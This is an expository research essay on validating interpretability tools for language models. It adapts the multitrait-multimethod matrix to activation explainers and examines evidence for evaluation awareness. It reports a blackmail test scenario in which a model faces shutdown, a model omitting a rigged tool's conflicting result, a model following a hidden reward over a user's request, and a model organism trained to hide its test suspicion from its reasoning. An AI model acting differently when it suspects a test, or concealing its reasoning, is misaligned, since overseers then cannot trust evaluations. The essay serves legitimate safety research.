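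Some planted traits may instead be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers train many model organisms to deny their secrets, whereas a natural quirk may involve no concealment. Facts added by fine-tuning can also be brittle, as the invented people were, while a natural trait may have developed over months of training and affect how the model processes everything it reads. Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to answer in Russian was natural, and the NLA explanations persistently mentioned Russian.

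A score on planted traits isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on how well an explainer will do on natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models with traits planted in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future model with a real problem. An explainer's score is more likely to hold for a natural trait if it holds across all of them. When scores vary as widely as they did in their study, the average is a poor predictor of how the explainer will do on the next model an auditor examines.

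## Comparing several methods on several properties

When researchers haven't planted a known answer in the model, they often rely on agreement between tools. This seems safer than trusting a single tool, but two tools can share the same error. An activation oracle and an NLA might both indicate that the user is a minor because both associate spelling mistakes with youth, and then they would also agree, wrongly, about adults who spell badly. Agreement on one property can't show whether the tools are accurate or share an error. Measuring several properties with several methods can help distinguish the two, at least partly, and psychologists have had a standard layout for such results since 1959.

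### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire about honesty measures honesty, but also habits such as agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes. They therefore recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulating the correlations among all the scores.

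| Trait | Method | What the entry measures | Example with explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability | An oracle's "minor" scores from two wordings of the question |
| Same | Different | Convergent validity | An oracle's "minor" score and a probe's "minor" score |
| Different | Same | Overlap between traits plus the effect of the method | An oracle's "minor" score and its "non-native speaker" score |
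| Different | Different | Overlap between traits, plus anything the methods share | An oracle's "minor" score and a probe's "non-native speaker" score |

Campbell and Fiske judged the matrix by four criteria:

1. Different methods should agree about the same trait, with correlations clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of these correlations should be higher than those in its row and column that share neither trait nor method.
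3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

The first criterion concerns convergent evidence, and the other three concern discriminant evidence. Campbell and Fiske admitted that the second criterion sounds too obvious to need stating, but published tests often failed it. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren judged their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test was meant to measure the same traits. Judged courtesy correlated 0.74 with judged honesty but only 0.13 with the courtesy test. The courtesy test correlated just as well with judged honesty, at 0.14. The children had probably formed a general opinion of each classmate and rated every trait accordingly, which psychologists call a halo effect.

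In this scheme, agreement between methods lies on a continuum from reliability, where the methods are as similar as possible, to validity, where they are as different as possible. Two NLAs trained on the same target with different seeds are near the reliability end, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

### Building a matrix for explainers

"The user is a minor" and "the user is a non-native speaker" make a good pair of properties, because short sentences and grammatical mistakes could suggest either. A researcher might test for both with an activation oracle, an NLA and a probe, all applied to the same layer and token positions. Each method has to produce a number for each property. For the oracle, this could be the gap between its raw scores for "Yes" and "No". For the NLA, it could be the share of ten explanations in which a judge finds the property, and for the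 probe, its ordinary output.

With 400 conversations, the NLA would generate at most about two million tokens, which is manageable. The conversations should include equal numbers of adults and minors, and equal numbers of native and non-native speakers within each age group. If they included only a handful of minors, the "minor" scores would vary too little to reveal any correlations. The probe's training data needs the same balance, since a probe trained on minors who were all native speakers would partly learn to detect native speakers.

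Balancing the users doesn't guarantee that the target's inferences about them are unrelated. The target may infer that a foreign adult is a teenager, and an accurate explainer should then report both properties. Campbell and Fiske advise including at least two traits that should be independent, because any correlation between those traits is easier to attribute to the methods. A researcher could add a property for this purpose, such as whether the user has a pet.

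It also helps to add a property that is easy to confuse with the one of interest. In Campbell and Fiske's example, social poise is easy to tell apart from an interest in art but should also be distinguishable from leadership. For "non-native speaker", an easily confused property is "this text is a translation", and the Russian replies of Claude Opus 4.6 did not settle the distinction between the two. A matrix can show that a measure is distinct only from the properties the researcher thought to include.

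### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each score is a sum of three parts:

$$x_{tm} = \lambda_m T_t + \mu_m M_m + e_{tm}$$

Here $T_t$ is how strongly the target represents property $t$ in a given conversation. $M_m$ is the bias of method $m$ in that conversation, which is the same for both properties. For instance, an oracle might lean towards "Yes" whenever the writing is informal, whatever the question. The last term is random error. The trait loading $\lambda_m$ and the method loading $\mu_m$ set how much the property and the bias affect the score. All scores, properties and biases have a variance of 1, so each squared loading is the share of the score's variance that comes from that source.

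| Method | Trait loading | Method loading | Variance from the property | Variance from the method | Variance from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| NLA | 0.5 | 0.6 | 25% | 36% | 39% |
| Probe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Let the two properties correlate at 0.2 and let the three biases be unrelated for now. The correlation between two methods measuring the same property is the product of their trait loadings, so for the oracle and the probe it is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. For different properties and different methods, the correlation is 0.2 times that product. For different properties and the same method, it is $0.2\lambda_m^2 + \mu_m^2$, because the method's bias affects both scores. This gives the full matrix, with the same-property correlations in bold and the reliabilities in brackets.

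| | Oracle: minor | Oracle: non-native | NLA: minor | NLA: non-native | Probe: minor | Probe: non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle: minor | (0.72) | | | | | |
| Oracle: non-native | 0.43 | (0.72) | | | | |
| NLA: minor | **0.30** | 0.06 | (0.61) | | | |
| NLA: non-native | 0.06 | **0.30** | 0.41 | (0.61) | | |
| Probe: minor | **0.48** | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.08 | (0.68) | |
| Probe: non-native | 0.10 | **0.48** | 0.08 | **0.40** | 0.17 | (0.68) |

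The first two criteria are met in every case. Every bold figure is well above zero and far above the correlations between measurements that share neither property nor method.

The third criterion is not met in half of the comparisons. The oracle and the probe pass both of theirs, since 0.48 is higher than 0.43 and 0.17. The oracle and the NLA fail both, since 0.30 is lower than 0.43 and 0.41. The oracle's score for "minor" therefore predicts its own score for "non-native speaker" better than it predicts the NLA's score for "minor". The NLA and the probe pass one and narrowly fail the other, since 0.40 is higher than the probe's 0.17 but lower than the NLA's 0.41. With 400 conversations, a correlation of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the shortfall of 0.01 is negligible, but the gap between 0.30 and 0.43 is unlikely to be due to chance.

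The fourth criterion needs a third property. With only two, there is a single relationship between properties and no pattern to compare.

### When two methods share a bias

If the biases of the oracle and the NLA correlate at 0.5 and everything else stays the same, every correlation between the two methods rises by $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.18$.

| Oracle and NLA | Unrelated biases | Biases correlated at 0.5 |
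|---|---|---|
| Same property | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Different properties | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Neither tool has become more accurate, but their agreement now looks as good as the agreement between the oracle and the probe. The two comparisons that failed the third criterion now pass, because 0.48 is higher than 0.43 and 0.41. The correlation between the tools' average score and the true property also falls from 0.68 to 0.64, because the shared bias does not average out.

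Campbell and Fiske anticipated this problem. Overlap between methods raises the whole block of correlations, so they recommended checking how much higher the same-trait values are than the different-trait values. They called this relative validity and thought it might be all that researchers can hope for in practice. Here the difference correctly stays at 0.24.

A researcher who looked only at the same-property correlations could even rank the tools wrongly. With unrelated biases, three such correlations are enough to recover each method's trait loading. For the oracle,

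$$\lambda_{\text{oracle}}^2 = \frac{r_{\text{oracle, probe}} \times r_{\text{oracle, NLA}}}{r_{\text{NLA, probe}}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.30}{0.40} = 0.36$$

which gives the correct loading of 0.6. With the shared bias, the same formula gives 0.76 for the oracle, 0.63 for the NLA and 0.63 for the probe. The probe is really the best of the three, but it now appears to be worse than the oracle and no better than the NLA, because it doesn't share their mistake.

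The shared bias shows up in the different-property correlations. When the methods' biases are unrelated, each pair's different-property correlation divided by its same-property correlation equals the correlation between the properties, 0.2. With the shared bias, this ratio is still 0.2 for the two pairs that include the probe, but it rises to 0.5 for the oracle and the NLA.

This check needs at least one method without the bias. If the probe had the bias too, all three ratios would rise, and the two properties would look closely related. Campbell and Fiske describe the same ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. One analysis attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, which could have been broad technical competence or an effect of the multiple-choice format that all the questions shared.

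### Why explainers are likely to share biases

The oracle and the verbalizer usually start as copies of the target, so they begin with the same associations. If the base model associates exclamation marks with teenagers, both may report a teenager whether or not the target inferred one. The overlap is greatest when the oracle is made from an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 into oracles, which did better than oracles with no earlier training in reading activations. This is a reasonable way to get a capable oracle, but an auditor shouldn't use one to corroborate the NLA it came from.

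Methods can also agree because they were trained on the same text. The three main Claude NLAs used identical training data, including the warm-start summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Any habit in those summaries, such as guessing a writer's nationality from small cues, could appear in all three. Agreement between the NLAs of two different Claude models would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that an explanation is correct.

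Text inversion can also make explainers agree, since both could infer that the user is a minor from the words "my mum won't let me". Besides the controls described earlier, a researcher could add a language model that reads only the transcript to the matrix. If the oracle and the NLA no longer agree once that model's score is held constant, the text is enough to explain their agreement. That wouldn't prove text inversion, because accurate explanations of the target's inferences would also depend on the text.

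Finally, the same judge may grade everything. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, observers watched people in a group and rated their popularity and expansiveness in a single task. The two ratings correlated at 0.84. The correlation was 0.47 when group members supplied the same two measures through separate tasks. A judge that grades an explanation for both "minor" and "non-native speaker" in one prompt is doing what the observers did, so separate prompts are safer. Using different explanations for each property is better still, because one stray reference to a foreign classroom could otherwise raise both scores.

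Language models may also have firm expectations about which properties go together. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in workplace questionnaires as those people. The models' answers were too coherent. The study tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third. None appeared in the employees' own answers, but four appeared in the models'. Filling in a survey is different from explaining an activation, but explainers and judges with similar expectations could pass the fourth criterion by imposing the same pattern on every conversation.

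The order in which methods are applied also matters. In a study of trainee clinical psychologists, staff and teammate ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.71, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own. The correlation between the trainees' self-ratings and their teammates' ratings was 0.46, and Campbell and Fiske considered this pair the most clearly independent. An auditing agent that reads NLA explanations before deciding what to ask an oracle has the same problem as the staff, because its second measurement depends on the first. Running both tools before reading either output would avoid this.

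### Agreement with sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

The published checks on NLAs compare them with tools that resemble them less than a second explainer would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder features supported the claims in NLA explanations, and they report strong agreement overall. They add that agreement is hard to measure because NLA claims are often more specific than the broad concepts that features capture. A feature for Korean history would fit both the true claim that a text concerns the Joseon dynasty and the invented citation of the dynasty's annals. This may explain why the same NLAs can agree well with the features and still make many false claims.

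Sparse autoencoders can invent little detail, so they provide a fairly independent check on the explanations, although both methods read the same activation and train on reconstruction. The comparison still lacks discriminant evidence, which would come from measuring how often the features of one activation support the explanation of another activation from a similar text. If this happened nearly as often as it does for matched pairs, the agreement would show only that both methods can detect the topic.

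Attribution graphs provide a more demanding comparison because they estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output, and so concern the model's processing as well as the contents of one vector. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before seeing the tool's result and relied on its own answer. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for 92 that came from the tool's result.

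This is good convergent evidence for a narrow claim about where the answer came from. But the explanations also mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, because the explanations at earlier tokens didn't mention deception. The graph can't show whether they are right, because it would probably look much the same whether the model trusted its own arithmetic or wanted to hide the tool's result.

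Šekrst and Geld point out that an attribution graph is only a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the model. In the arithmetic case, that would mean suppressing the features for 91 and checking whether the model outputs 492.

The study of unexpected language switches includes some discriminant evidence. In the five transcripts, the verbalizer almost never mentioned a foreign language other than the one the model was about to use. This rules out a verbalizer that brings up foreign languages at random, but it doesn't distinguish a Russian-speaking user from a translated text.

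Šekrst and Geld find a similar gap in the evidence that NLAs can detect a model's suspicion of being tested. The NLA scores change as expected when researchers change the conditions, but a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change the same way. A matrix could list "suspects a test" and "the prompt looks like a benchmark" as separate properties and show whether any method distinguishes them.

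### Estimating the share of each source

The loadings in the worked example were known, but with real data researchers have to estimate them, usually by fitting a factor model, which explains the observed correlations through a smaller number of unobserved variables. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the version closest to Campbell and Fiske's thinking. It has one factor for each trait and one for each method, and it allows trait factors to correlate with each other and method factors to correlate with each other.

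Two properties and three methods are too few for this model. It has 16 unknowns (12 loadings, one correlation between the properties and three between the methods), but the matrix contains only 15 correlations. Adding a third property gives 36 correlations for 24 unknowns. Even with enough data, the fitting procedure often finds no solution or an impossible one with negative variances. Marsh and colleagues note that this happens even with data simulated to match the model.

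Researchers have simplified the model in several ways to make it easier to fit, each of which has a drawback for explainers:

- Forcing the methods to be uncorrelated assumes away the main worry about oracles and NLAs. The model would have to attribute any shared bias to something else, most likely the properties.
- Removing one method factor turns that method into the reference for the others. The probe would be the natural choice, but "minor" would then mean whatever the probe measures, including its mistakes.
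- Replacing the method factors with correlated errors lets scores from the same method share an error. The usual form still treats the errors of different methods as unrelated.

Experts don't agree on which model is best. Marsh and colleagues suggest going back to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, but with better correlations. Researchers would measure each combination of trait and method in several ways, use these repeated measures to remove random error, and then test each criterion with standard errors. Repeating measurements is easier with explainers than with people, because an oracle can answer four wordings of a question, a verbalizer can write four sets of explanations, and a researcher can train several probes on separate data.

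Removing random error doesn't remove bias. In the worked example with unrelated biases, removing random error would raise the agreement between the NLA and the probe from 0.40 to 0.62, but also the NLA's correlation between the two properties from 0.41 to 0.67. The same comparisons would fail, and the one that failed by 0.01 would fail by 0.05.

Marsh and colleagues also warn against treating the second dimension of the matrix as mere error. Their example uses data from 18,047 students on five measures, such as interest and achievement, in each of five school subjects. A student may really like physics but not biology, so a difference between subjects isn't necessarily measurement error. Similarly, a researcher who used layers as the methods in a matrix for explainers could mistake real differences in processing for method variance.

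### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to have compiled a full matrix for activation explainers, with at least two properties, at least two methods and all the correlations between them. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) come closest in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They then looked for the quirks with an activation oracle, steering, the logit lens (which converts an activation directly into scores for words) and the Jacobian lens (a variant that corrects for differences between layers).

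The study tested discriminant validity by applying the judge for each quirk to the results for models with other quirks, to see how often a tool seemed to find a quirk that wasn't there. The oracle almost never did. The logit lens was less convincing, because its scores for the correct quirk were often below this noise floor. However, quirks about cakes and submarines are easy to tell apart, so the test is more like distinguishing poise from an interest in art than distinguishing poise from leadership.

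The evidence that the methods converge is mixed. Models that had acquired their quirk during a realistic stage of general training were among the hardest to read for both the oracle and steering, but the logit lens gave a different result for Italian food. Agreement among steering and the two lenses would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because all three used the same activation differences and the two lenses are identical at the last layer.

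The missing correlations also can't be computed from this design, because Szablewski and colleagues matched the models within each group on how often they showed their quirk. That was the right choice for studying how the training method affects what tools can find. A multitrait-multimethod study would need models whose quirks varied in strength, and scores from every tool for every quirk on every model.

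Method variance can be large in scores for automated descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Van der Ben and colleagues divided the variance in these scores between the type of autoencoder and the details of the scoring procedure. When the scoring model had to predict a feature's activity token by token, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance on one target model, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Two types of autoencoder differed by 0.44 standard deviations on this token-by-token measure but by 0.01 on another measure.

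In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) ran a full matrix on psychological traits inferred from text. They scored 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 scales, such as extraversion and attitude to gambling, once using features extracted with word lists and once using features extracted with a language model. The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, which fails Campbell and Fiske's first criterion. The correlations between different traits were about as low.

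Harry and colleagues are more optimistic and attribute the low figure of 0.06 to differences in calibration, because the two 26-score profiles of the same post correlated at 0.71 on average. But a correlation doesn't change when one method gives higher or more widely spread scores than the other, so calibration in that sense can't explain the 0.06. The 0.71 could arise if both methods gave nearly every post the same typical profile, which is plausible because GPT-4o converted the features into scores for both methods, and some scales run from 1 to 5 while others go up to 7. Comparing the profiles of two different posts would show how much of the 0.71 depends on the post. Agreement between explainers could be misleading in the same way. Two explainers might agree that a user probably speaks English and probably isn't a minor, but they would agree on this about almost any user.

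*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam et al., 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for evaluating what language models write. Its table sorts evaluation metrics by trait and method, but each method appears with only one trait. Paraphrasing a prompt, for instance, measures only instability. Without a second trait measured by the same method, researchers can't make the comparison that the third criterion requires or separate the method's effect from the trait's.

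A first matrix on explainers may well show little agreement between methods. Campbell and Fiske considered this a common outcome and suggested asking whether both methods are inadequate, only one is, or the trait is really more than one thing. The last explanation is worth checking in language models. A target model might represent "writes like a teenager" separately from "is legally a child", with the first affecting its tone and the second affecting which topics it will discuss. An oracle and a probe could then disagree about "minor" and both be accurate, and the researcher would need to split the property in two.

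## Testing claims about beliefs and plans that cannot be observed

Agreement between several methods can show that they respond to the same thing, but not that this thing is a belief. Unless researchers planted the belief, they have no known answer to check an explanation against, but they can still work out what should happen if the explanation is true. The belief should be more common in some situations than in others, it should change when its causes change, and altering it should alter the model's behavior.

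The best-studied case is evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Developers mostly look for this suspicion in what the model writes, which can mislead them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

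### Comparing tests with ordinary use

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. In one test scenario, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail Kyle and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

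To measure evaluation awareness more widely, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader check each token's explanation for signs of it. This grader agreed with two of the authors on 97% of 186 explanations. They counted a transcript as aware if the grader flagged any of its 50 explanations. A separate grader looked for suspicion in the model's own words.

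They then compared transcripts from 16 evaluations with transcripts of ordinary use. Psychologists call this known-groups evidence. For example, a depression questionnaire should give higher scores to people in treatment for depression than to other people. The NLA measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never expressed suspicion in words. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model does something destructive while coding, compared with under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

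The blackmail test was the only evaluation on which the model voiced suspicion more than 5% of the time, and the NLA measure was lower than the rate of stated suspicion on that test. Sampling explains part of the gap, because stated suspicion takes up few of the thousands of tokens in a response. If 40 tokens out of 4,000 carried the suspicion, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. But sampling can't explain the whole gap, since even the explanations of tokens next to the statement showed no suspicion. The model's statements are a partial check on the NLA, which missed some of the cases they reveal. A low NLA score on another evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

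### What 50 chances do to an error rate

Suppose that the model suspects nothing and that each explanation has a probability $p$ of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly counting the transcript as aware is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per explanation, this comes to 4.9%. A procedure that gets 999 out of 1,000 such explanations right could therefore bring an evaluation to about the 5% threshold even if there is no suspicion in the model.

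In practice, the grader's errors probably cluster, because whatever misleads it at one token is likely to mislead it elsewhere in the same transcript. The same number of false flags then falls in fewer transcripts, so it is safer to measure the error rate on whole transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, a coding tool. The grader flagged 2 of them, or 4%, which they treated as an approximate noise floor. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so a score of 6% or 7% is not clearly above it. The scores of 16% and 26% are more convincing, especially given the rate of under 1% on Claude.ai.

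The rule also makes the percentages hard to interpret. A score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. If flags were spread evenly and independently, a score of 26% would mean the grader flagged only 0.6% of explanations, and reading 25 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would cut the score to 14%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions.

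### Steering and more realistic prompts

Tests and ordinary conversations differ in many ways, so the researchers also tried to change the model's suspicion directly. They computed steering vectors from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt. They added or subtracted these vectors at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the length of a typical activation. On all six evaluations, adding the vectors raised the NLA measure and subtracting them lowered it. The six included two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, on which the model did not voice suspicion.

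The increases are weaker evidence than they seem because the verbalizer was reading activations that contained the added vector. It could detect the concept researchers had just added even if the model had suspected nothing beforehand. The decreases are more informative because the explanations must already have contained some sign of suspicion for steering to remove. On three alignment evaluations, stronger negative steering steadily reduced both the NLA measure and the suspicion that the model put into words, which links the measure to something outside the NLA.

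In another experiment, Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. One GPQA prompt was a multiple-choice question about the identity of an unknown compound. Claude turned it into a chatty message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted to identify it. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

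Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested would be simpler than using an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model that rereads a whole transcript may connect clues it had not connected at the time, and because a deceptive model could lie. They suggest that a verbalizer is less able to make such inferences because it receives only one activation. That is plausible, but a verbalizer can still guess from whatever text it recovers from that activation.

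### A suspected test or an artificial prompt

Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way, and none of these results rules this out. The rewritten GPQA question has this problem because Claude changed its layout, tone and apparent purpose all at once.

Some of the explanations counted as evidence of awareness strengthen this objection, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions". A model could recognise the style of a benchmark while helping a student who had pasted in an old exam question. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so their explanations may have correctly described the topic without revealing any belief about the model's own situation.

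Probes for evaluation awareness have this weakness. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the purpose of a prompt separately from its format. To produce ordinary-use prompts in a benchmark format, a language model rewrote real user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual user requests, and another on all four combinations of purpose and format. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts for Llama-3.1-8B as evaluations.

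| Probe's training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Ordinary use, benchmark format | Ordinary use, casual format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual use only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

The influence of purpose and format can be calculated from these rates. If $s$ is the share of prompts that the probe classifies as evaluations, with $B$ and $C$ for benchmark and casual format and $T$ and $O$ for test and ordinary use, then

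$$\text{purpose} = \frac{(s_{BT} - s_{BO}) + (s_{CT} - s_{CO})}{2}, \qquad \text{format} = \frac{(s_{BT} - s_{CT}) + (s_{BO} - s_{CO})}{2}$$

For the first probe, purpose makes a difference of about 2 percentage points and format makes a difference of about 97. For the second, purpose makes a difference of about 96 points and format about 3.

The second probe may look better than it is. All the ordinary-use prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the test prompts came from other datasets, so the probe could have learned to recognise the source of a prompt. It also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, as one would expect if it had not learned a general concept of being tested.

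Matching the wording more closely solves only part of the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, where one prompt in each pair presents the task as a test. This probe can't rely on layout, but it could be detecting words about testing. The datasets used to check it include both benchmarks and real chats, which again differ in format.

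Language models also rely on format when they classify prompts as tests or ordinary use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that the best AUC among open models fell from 0.714 on chat transcripts to 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts. Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance. So an artificial format may be one of a model's actual reasons for suspecting a test. An NLA score that rises with benchmark formatting may therefore be correct, but it is misleading if the model's suspicion does not rise too.

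A discriminant test for the NLA would vary the prompt's appearance independently of the clues that could make the model suspect it is being tested. These clues shouldn't include words such as "test" or "evaluation", because the verbalizer could recover those from the text. One possible clue is an earlier message identical to the current one except for the user's name, which would suggest that someone is using a template.

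| Prompt | NLA score if it measures suspicion | NLA score if it measures artificial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style question, with clues that someone is testing the model | High | High |
| Exam-style question from a student with believable details about their homework | Low | High |
| Casual request, with the same clues | High | Low |
| Casual request with believable details about the user's life | Low | Low |

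Researchers could add a fifth group of conversations, about designing tests for some other model, to check whether the score merely reflects the topic. They would also need to confirm that the model notices the clues, for instance by asking separate copies whether each conversation looks like a test. If the copies don't notice the clues, a low NLA score in the third row can't be used to judge the NLA. Distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 10% takes about 200 transcripts in each group, so the four main groups would require 40,000 explanations at 50 per transcript. That is expensive, but possible for a developer that already uses NLAs in its audits.

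The test might also show that the model has more than one kind of suspicion. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of evaluation awareness across open models and found that only 1 of 15 correlations was statistically significant. That correlation was strong (−0.79), with models that were better at recognising tests being less resistant to changes in how a prompt was framed. The weak correlations among the other measures suggest that no single score captures evaluation awareness.

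### A model that marks its own suspicion

Researchers can get a label for each conversation by training a model to signal when it suspects it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained on about 164,000 synthetic documents. The documents are about X100, a fictional series of models that write § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep writing the symbol in its answers but to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The table shows how often the symbol appeared when the system prompt identified the model as an X100 and, in two conditions, also told it whether it was being evaluated.

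| Prompts | Not told | Told it is being evaluated | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat user conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The questions were the same in all three conditions, so the symbol can't depend on format alone. However, the model could be responding to the explicit mention of evaluation in the system prompt without forming any view of its situation. Without that mention, it mostly used the symbol for prompts that looked like exams. The symbol correlated at 0.42 with the original Qwen model's remarks that a question looked like a test, but at −0.09 with its remarks that the user was trying to evaluate it. In simulated workplace scenarios that include blackmail opportunities, the symbol appeared less than 1% of the time, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation.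 The model organism is therefore a poor stand-in for the suspicion that Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses in its blackmail test.

The researchers then checked whether tools built on the original Qwen model could predict the symbol from earlier activations. At the best position, just before the model starts its reasoning, the activation oracle had a median AUC of 0.632 across four datasets. It scored 0.716 on the BBH reasoning problems and 0.562 on WildChat, and was no better than chance on prompts with planted hints of a test. A copy of Qwen without the oracle training reached 0.580 with its own best settings, so the training added little. The best probe reached 0.661 and the Jacobian lens 0.717.

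Even these modest scores are probably too high, because the researchers reported the best of many positions and settings. When they tried 12 directions unrelated to evaluation, the 95th percentile of the scores at the same position was 0.692, higher than the best probe's score. The BBH results have another problem because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

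The tools may have failed because the model had not yet recognised the test at the points where they read its activations. A probe trained on the symbol could show whether the activations contained the information. The study didn't include an NLA, so it doesn't contradict the Opus 4.6 results. An obvious next step would be to apply the 50-token procedure to this model.

### Steering with an edited explanation

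Researchers can also test a claim about a plan or a belief by editing the explanation and steering the model with the resulting change. In the carrot couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed not only "rabbit" to "mouse" but also "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

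At strengths $\alpha$ of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". It used "mouse" and "house" about equally often, but fewer than 80% of the lines ended cleanly in either word. One ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The steering result shows that the reconstructor can turn the words of an explanation into a vector with a matching effect on the model. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because a vector that pushes the model towards mice might work even if the model had no plan. A useful control would be to apply the same vector to couplets whose explanations mention no planned rhyme. If "mouse" appeared just as often there, the steering would not support the claim about a plan.

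The researchers also tried replacing the model's activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, possibly because the plan matters more at another layer or is spread over several tokens. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the replacement consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The evidence for a plan at the tested location is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Opus.

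The reward experiment avoids one weakness of the rhyme experiment because the edited explanation doesn't contain the answer the model is supposed to give. The system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of a single token in the system prompt and steered the model at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector, and it always answered with a number.

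Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have reacted as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers lose points. A simpler possibility is that steering only weakened the information about the reward, without making the model believe in a penalty. This could have produced the same result, because Opus always gave an odd number, as requested, when it wasn't given the reward formula.

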